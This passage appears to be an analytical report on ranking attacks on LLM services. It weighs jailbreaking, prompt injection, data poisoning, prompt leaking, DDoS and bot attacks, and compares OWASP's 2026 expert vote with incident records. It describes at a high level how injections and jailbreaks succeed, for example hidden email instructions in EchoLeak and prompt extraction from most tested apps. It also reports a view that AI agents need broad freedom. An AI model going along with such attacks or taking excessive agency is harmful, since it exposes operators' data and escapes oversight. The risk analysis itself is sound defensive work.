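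Each cell gives the frequency, the harm and the score with equal weights.

| Attack | Public chatbot | Internal assistant | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 4, 3: **3.5** | 2, 3: **2.5** | 4, 3: **3.5** |
| Bot attack | 5, 2: **3.5** | 2, 4: **3.0** | 5, 3: **4.0** |
| Data poisoning | 1, 5: **3.0** | 3, 4: **3.5** | 3, 5: **4.0** |
| Jailbreaking | 5, 3: **4.0** | 2, 3: **2.5** | 5, 4: **4.5** |
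| Prompt leaking | 3, 1: **2.0** | 1, 1: **1.0** | 3, 2: **2.5** |

Poisoning rises from fourth on the chatbot to first on the internal assistant. It leads there whenever frequency has any weight, because no other attack is rated higher for either frequency or harm. On the agent, jailbreaking leads with equal weights, and poisoning leads when the weight on frequency is below one third. The chatbot has the same crossing point by coincidence.

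If a team classified planted instructions as prompt injection, as OWASP does, much of poisoning's score on these two services would move to that category. The order also depends on the details of each service. Poisoning would deserve a lower frequency score for an internal assistant that reads only documents approved by two people, and jailbreaking would deserve a lower harm score for an agent that needs a person's approval for every payment.

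### Reporting a range of ranks

Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. On the public chatbot, jailbreaking is at least as frequent and at least as harmful as DDoS, bot attacks and prompt leaking, and it rates higher than each of them on at least one criterion. It therefore ranks above all three under any weights that count both criteria, and also if the operator multiplies the two ratings together or replaces the rating scale with other increasing numbers. DDoS and bot attacks both rank above prompt leaking for the same reason. These comparisons settle five of the ten pairs. The other five are poisoning against each of the other attacks, and DDoS against bot attacks.

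For those pairs, the operator can recompute the order over a range of reasonable weights and report each attack's best and worst rank. The middle column of this table varies the weight on frequency from 0.2 to 0.6. The last column also varies the two ratings that are hardest to estimate. Jailbreaking's harm ranges from 2 to 4 because nobody knows how often a jailbreak leads to a disaster, and poisoning's frequency ranges from 1 to 3 because many cases stay hidden. Tied attacks share the better rank.

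| Attack | Rank with equal weights | Range when the weights vary | Range when two ratings vary too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| DDoS | 2 (tied) | 2–3 | 1–4 |
| Bot attack | 2 (tied) | 2–4 | 1–4 |
| Data poisoning | 4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Prompt leaking | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the last column, only prompt leaking has a fixed rank. The ranges for the other attacks can make the evidence look weaker than it is, because they count an unlikely combination of inputs the same as a likely one. For example, DDoS comes first only if jailbreaking's harm is 2, poisoning's frequency is 1 and the weight on frequency is between about 0.4 and 0.5. It helps to also report how often each result occurs. If every weight from 0.2 to 0.6 is equally plausible and the ratings stay fixed, jailbreaking leads in two thirds of cases and poisoning in one third.

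Operators with estimates in real units can do the same with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input, calculates the losses, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose 500 to 2,000 jailbreaks succeed each year, at an average cost of $20 to $500 each, and poisoning succeeds once every 5 to 50 years, at a cost of $200,000 to $2 million. Assume also that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, that values are spread symmetrically around the middle on a logarithmic scale, and that the inputs are independent. The typical yearly loss is then about $100,000 for jailbreaking and $40,000 for poisoning, but jailbreaking costs more in only about 74% of draws.

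If the estimates come from several experts, each draw should take all its inputs from one expert, as Murray and colleagues do. One expert may expect many attacks that each cause a small loss, and another may expect a few that each cause a large one. Mixing their answers would produce combinations that neither believes. The operator can then publish "jailbreaking above poisoning, 74%" with the ranges it used, so that a reader who thinks $2 million is too low for the worst poisoning can change that number and recalculate.

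## Comparing experts' rankings with recorded incidents

A ranking built from sensible ratings and weights can still be wrong, so it helps to compare it with recorded incidents. OWASP first did this in its 2026 list. The experts voted prompt injection the worst risk, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

### How OWASP made the 2026 list

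Earlier editions relied entirely on the judgment of security practitioners. For 2026, hundreds of practitioners voted again, and the project also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm done by AI. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes the project's founder, Steve Wilson, as saying that his team built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category, and found that 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for 75% of the result and the records for 25%.

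The project's leaders justified this split by saying that the list is a consensus product and that a single year of incident data is noisy. They argued that giving the record a quarter of the weight allows it to move a category by a tier when it differs sharply from the vote, without making the list depend too heavily on imperfect data. These are good reasons to give the record less than half the weight, but they would support 10% or 40% about as well as 25%.

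The classifiers could not sort 1,075 records, or 14% of the total. That is more than the average of about 660 sorted records in each of the ten categories. Some records may be too vague to sort, such as a news report that somebody "tricked a chatbot". If most of the vague records involve one kind of attack, leaving them out could lower that kind's rank.

Classifier mistakes matter most for small categories. Suppose 2,000 records concern misinformation and 100 concern prompt injection. If the classifiers wrongly label 5% of the misinformation records as prompt injection, they add 100 false cases and double the prompt injection count. Neither ReversingLabs nor OWASP's (2026) press release about the list gives the classifiers' error rates.

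A large vote cancels out individual quirks, but it can't remove a mistake that most voters share. These voters could share mistakes because they read the same news and knew the previous list.

The table shows how the ranks changed and where the five attacks belong. Bot attacks have no category of their own.

| Category in 2026 | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Attack it contains | Vote and record |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
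| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | **Jailbreaking** | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the record |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Some bot attacks | Agree |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | – | Agree |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | **Data poisoning** | – |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | **DDoS**, in part, and some bot attacks | Voters raised it |
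| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | – | Near the bottom in the vote, near the top in the record |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | **Prompt leaking** | – |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | – | – |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | – | – |

Six of the ten categories kept the same order relative to one another, and any changes in their ranks came from the other four moving. Data poisoning fell from fourth to fifth only because excessive agency overtook it. Prompt leaking's category fell from seventh to eighth because unbounded consumption and misinformation passed it while improper output handling dropped below it. Neither fall is evidence that the attack has become less dangerous. Advait Patel, an engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, similarly calls the drop in output handling "a relative move on a crowded list".

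Anyone who cites the list should name the edition. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), part of a series on a Taiwanese technology site, reports that on August 5 and 12 the project's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest. The 2026 edition was on a separate page of the same website.

### Where the vote and the record agree

Sensitive information disclosure, in which a service reveals private or confidential data, stayed second in OWASP's ranking. OWASP found that practitioners' opinions closely matched the recorded incidents. It has more confidence in this entry than in any other, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Citadelo, a company that tests software security.

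Both the expert vote and the incident record supported excessive agency's rise from sixth to third. Jeremy London of Keeper Security attributes the rise to a change in how companies use models. He says most applications were simple chat windows or single-step tools when the list began, but by 2026 agents that have memory and can change files had become normal. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, says in OWASP's press release that excessive agency is where expert judgment and the record agree most clearly. Invicti says the same, but in the same article it calls sensitive information disclosure the only entry where the two sources fully agree. Neither OWASP's release nor Invicti's article gives the complete vote and incident rankings, which would settle the matter.

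Agreement between experts' rankings and recorded incidents is better evidence than either source alone. But it is weaker than agreement between two independent measurements, because practitioners hear about many of the same incidents that the databases collect. A well-publicized data leak can add a record to a database and also lead many practitioners to vote for that category.

ReversingLabs also found a critic of the high rank given to excessive agency, Larry Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize. He argues that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it would leave it less secure. He objects mainly to the remedy, so the recorded incidents could still be an accurate guide to where the damage occurs, even if he is right about how to fix agents.

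Neither of these categories corresponds to one of the five attacks, so the best-supported entries on OWASP's list help little in ranking the five.

### Where they disagree

Patel explains the disagreements by saying that the vote reflects practitioners' worries, while the incidents show what has caused harm. The two can differ without either being wrong, because people can reasonably worry about something that has not happened yet.

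Experts' votes and recorded incidents differ most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. It moved from ninth to seventh in the ranking. Invicti suggests that voters were thinking of people who believe a chatbot's wrong answers, whereas a wrong answer can now trigger an action in another program. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a serious flaw that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

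That example also shows a weakness of raw counts. If the engineer's time costs $100 an hour, the mistake costs $300, yet it counts as one incident, the same as the theft of a company's customer records. A category can rank near the top because it contains many small losses. The record measures how often something went wrong and somebody wrote it down, which is closer to frequency than to risk.

Misinformation also usually has no attacker, since models make mistakes on their own. An operator comparing attacks could leave the category out, but might then miss some poisoning that nobody traced. If 2% of 1,000 misinformation records came from untraced poisoning, the operator would miss 20 cases.

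Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth, the largest climb on the list. Help Net Security attributes the rise to practitioners giving more weight to attacks that exhaust computing resources or money. One technical reason for the concern, according to Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, is that a single request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including calls to other services and retries of failed steps. Cohen adds that an agent stuck in a loop can cost as much with no attacker involved. The climb therefore shows that practitioners are more worried about cost, not that DDoS attacks have become more frequent or more harmful.

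### Why averaging the ranks does not give OWASP's order

A simple way to combine the two sources would be to average the ranks:

combined rank = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank in the record.

Prompt injection was first in the vote and no higher than eleventh in the record, so its combined rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, or 3.75 if it was twelfth in the record. A category that came second in both would score 2.0, and one that came third in both would score 3.0, so either would finish ahead of it. Sensitive information disclosure is second on the final list, and the sources agree about it, so it was probably near the top of both. If the final list used a weighted average of ranks, sensitive information disclosure should have beaten prompt injection.

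The same formula works well for misinformation. If it ranked ninth in the vote and second in the incident record, its combined rank would be 7.25, close to its actual place of seventh. OWASP may therefore have averaged something other than ranks, or treated prompt injection as a special case. The press accounts include the weights but not the formula, and OWASP's press release includes neither.

Averaging scores instead of ranks could put prompt injection first, because scores show how far apart the categories are, not just their order. In this invented example, both sources give scores from 0 to 10.

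| Category | Vote | Record | Combined, 75% vote and 25% record |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 0.5 | 7.63 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 7 | 8 | 7.25 |

Prompt injection ranks first because voters preferred it by a wide margin. With these scores, sensitive information disclosure would rank first if the vote's weight fell below about 71%. OWASP's choice of 75% may have determined which risk came first on its list, or it may have made no difference, but the accounts don't include the scores needed to tell.

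Alternatively, the project's leaders may have used their judgment. Invicti calls OWASP's explanation for the low incident count the main reason that prompt injection kept its place. If the leaders set the count aside because they thought it misleading, the record had less than a 25% influence on this category. That could be the right decision, but prompt injection would then rank first more because of an argument about the data than because of a calculation from it.

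### Whether strong defenses explain the low count

OWASP argues that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". It uses the term "defense effect" for a low incident count that results from heavy defense rather than low danger.

The effect is possible. Suppose attackers make a million prompt injection attempts in a year, and defenses stop all but 500. They also make 5,000 attempts at another attack that operators barely defend against, and 1,000 succeed, twice as many as for prompt injection. If operators removed the prompt injection defenses and one attempt in ten got through, 100,000 injections would succeed.

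In risk management, inherent risk is the danger before defenses are applied, and residual risk is the danger that remains afterwards. Inherent risk matters when deciding whether to remove a filter, while deciding how to spend extra money depends on the residual risk and how much of it the money would remove. OWASP's voters may have had either kind in mind, so two voters who agreed on the facts could still have voted differently.

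#### Other explanations for the same count

Prompt injection might do little harm. Many people try it, but most may gain nothing worth reporting. Operators may also fail to notice successful attacks, or not publicly disclose the ones they notice.

A fourth explanation is that the injections are recorded under other names. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), from a French-language security site, describes a diagram of three rings in OWASP's document. The outer ring holds the ways in: prompt injection, supply chain attacks and poisoning. The middle ring holds categories that make an attack worse: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, embedding weaknesses and improper output handling. The center holds the final harms: disclosure of sensitive information, unbounded consumption and misinformation. Eric notes that OWASP draws the middle categories with dashed lines because they can belong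 to more than one ring. For instance, a compromised tool can start an attack as well as make it worse.

One attack can pass through all three rings. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's workplace assistant, began with hidden instructions in an email and could have disclosed company data. A classifier that assigned each incident a single category based on its outcome would count EchoLeak as sensitive information disclosure, not as prompt injection.

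The published results only partly fit this explanation. If the classifiers sorted mostly by outcome, all three categories at the center should rank high among recorded incidents. Sensitive information disclosure and misinformation did, but unbounded consumption apparently did not, since voters were responsible for its rise. Excessive agency also ranked high, although it is in the middle ring.

#### How well the defense effect fits other evidence

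Attempts seem to be common, as OWASP's argument requires. The security company Check Point found that long malicious prompts made up nearly 1% of what it observed in May 2026, so the count is unlikely to be low just because few people try.

Attacks often succeed in tests. The UK AI Security Institute got around the safeguards of every system it tried to break, and Yang and colleagues extracted the prompts of 89% of the applications they tested. OWASP's older list counted such leaks as prompt injection. Strong defenses can't explain why so few of these leaks appear in incident databases. More likely, most do no visible harm, so nobody reports them.

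Wilson's own remarks also give some reason to doubt the defense effect. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo says in the same article that every countermeasure lowers the probability of an attack but none brings it to zero, because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. If they are right, the models' own resistance probably isn't what keeps the count low.

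The two positions are compatible if most of the protection comes from the software around the model. An assistant that can read only one customer's record may obey a hidden instruction and still do so little harm that the incident never reaches a public database. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, says that limiting a fooled agent to one record turns "a breach into a log entry". This version of the defense effect is more plausible than one in which filters stop nearly every attempt.

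Even so, if a low incident count is evidence of strong defenses and a high count is evidence of a dangerous attack, no count could move prompt injection down the list. OWASP would need to say in advance what kind of evidence would lower its rank.

An analyst who adjusts one attack's rank to account for defenses should do the same for every attack. Operators also defend heavily against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, and the internet traffic company Cloudflare blocked all the attacks it counted. Someone who raises prompt injection's rank because of the defenses against it, but doesn't adjust the low number of outages in the same way, will underrate DDoS by comparison.

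#### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The four explanations predict different things, so better data could distinguish them.

| Explanation | Operators' private logs | Similar services with weak defenses | Incident records, read again by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defenses | Many attempts, few harmful successes | Many more harmful successes | Few injections under other categories |
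| Low danger | Few attempts, or successes that do no harm | Few harmful successes here too | Few injections under other categories |
| Unreported attacks | Many harmful successes that never became public | No clear prediction | Few injections under other categories |
| Misclassification | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Many injections under other categories |

The last column is the easiest to fill in because OWASP already has the records. Suppose they include 1,000 cases of sensitive information disclosure, and reviewers read a random 300 of them. If 60 of the 300 began with a prompt injection, the share is 20%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Between 155 and 245 of the 1,000 cases would then have begun with an injection. That might be enough to bring prompt injection back into the top ten on incidents alone. The reviewers should record how each case began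 and its final harm separately, so it can count once in each ranking.

Comparing well-defended and poorly defended services is harder, since they usually differ in other ways. A bank has better filters than a hobbyist, but it also attracts more determined attackers. An operator can avoid this problem by testing two isolated copies of one service, one with its usual defenses and one without, on the same sample of prompts from its logs. If 2 prompts in 10,000 cause harm with the defenses and 300 do without them, the defenses are clearly preventing harm, whereas counts of 2 and 3 would mean the attacks were never very dangerous. The test understates the defenses' value if they have already discouraged the better attackers, whose prompts would then be missing from the logs.

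Several explanations may each be partly true. For example, defenses may keep the count low, as OWASP suggests, while its classifiers also put some injections in other categories. Until somebody publishes tests of these explanations, the low count is compatible with prompt injection being either the worst risk on the list or a fairly ordinary one.

### What a rank correlation can show

A rank correlation puts the agreement between two orders into one number. The usual one, Spearman's, is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. With no ties, it is

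correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)],

where n is the number of categories.

Between OWASP's 2025 and 2026 lists, for example, improper output handling moved five places, unbounded consumption four, excessive agency three and misinformation two. Four other categories moved one place each, and two stayed where they were. The squares of these moves add up to 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 4 = 58, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 58 ÷ (10 × 99) = 0.65. Two random orders of ten categories would agree at least this well only about one time in 40. The correlation mainly shows that the ranking changed moderately, since hardly anyone would expect the two lists to be unrelated.

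Nobody can calculate the correlation between the vote and the record without the full rankings, but an invented case that resembles the known facts shows how to interpret it. Suppose the vote ranks prompt injection first and misinformation ninth, the record ranks misinformation first and prompt injection last, and both put the other eight categories in the same relative order. The correlation is then 0.12, which looks like almost no agreement, although the rankings disagree about only two categories.

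If investigators found enough unreported injections to put prompt injection first in the record as well, and the other categories kept their order, the correlation would rise to 0.66. With ten categories, a single correction can therefore make a vote that looked worthless look good. Anyone who publishes a rank correlation should also list the categories whose ranks differ most, because the correlation doesn't show which they are.

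The final list can't fairly be compared with the record, because the record helped determine it. In the first invented case, averaging the ranks using OWASP's weights raises the correlation with the record from 0.12 to 0.42, even though the voters know no more than before. A fair test would compare the 2026 vote with incidents from 2027, which had not yet happened when people voted.

Rank correlation also gives every place in the ranking equal weight. Swapping the first and second categories lowers the correlation as much as swapping the ninth and tenth, but an operator with money for only one defense cares much more about the first swap. The calculation uses only ranks, so a category with 2,000 incidents is one place above the next whether the next has 1,990 incidents or 20.

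### Other polls, and the missing one

In a 2025 survey by Lakera, a company that sells protection for AI applications, 15% of respondents reported an incident, and prompt injection was among the most common kinds. This is mild evidence against the view that injections rarely succeed, and it is consistent with many of them never reaching a public database. But respondents could report only what they had noticed, and Lakera's customers are people who worry about prompt injection. The 15% is also a share of respondents, not incidents, so a company that had fifty incidents may count once, and one incident may count twice if two colleagues both answered.

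An older Gartner poll of 169 people gave a different order from OWASP's. Data poisoning got 21%, denial of service 15% and prompt injection 13%. People who answer such polls aren't a random sample. Even if these 169 were, and each chose one answer, the eight-point gap between poisoning and prompt injection would have a margin of error of almost nine points, so chance alone could explain it. The poll is too weak to rank the attacks, but it is a reason not to assume that every group of experts puts prompt injection first.

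No published expert ranking appears to cover exactly these five attacks: DDoS, bot attacks, data poisoning, jailbreaking and prompt leaking. OWASP's list includes all but bot attacks, though some only as part of a broader category. Zahid and colleagues, who scored attacks on educational services, also did not score bot attacks separately.

An operator who wants such a ranking can ask a panel of experts. The disagreements above suggest giving each expert the same definitions and a description of one particular service, then asking for separate estimates of the number of successful attacks a year and the harm from each. Asking for both estimates with and without the current defenses would distinguish residual risk from inherent risk. The experts should answer before they see the operator's incident counts, because the counts could influence their estimates and make the later comparison a weaker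 test of their judgment.

Even a good result would be limited evidence, because five attacks can be ranked in only 120 orders. A panel guessing at random would get the order exactly right, or swap only one pair of neighbors, about 4% of the time. Any worse match could easily be luck. If bots are missing and only four attacks remain, random guessing would produce a perfect match about 4% of the time, and a match with one swapped pair would be weak evidence. The operator would learn more by comparing the experts' estimates with the recorded counts, since an expert who predicts 50 successful jailbreaks in a year with 1,200 has made a large mistake even if the order is right.
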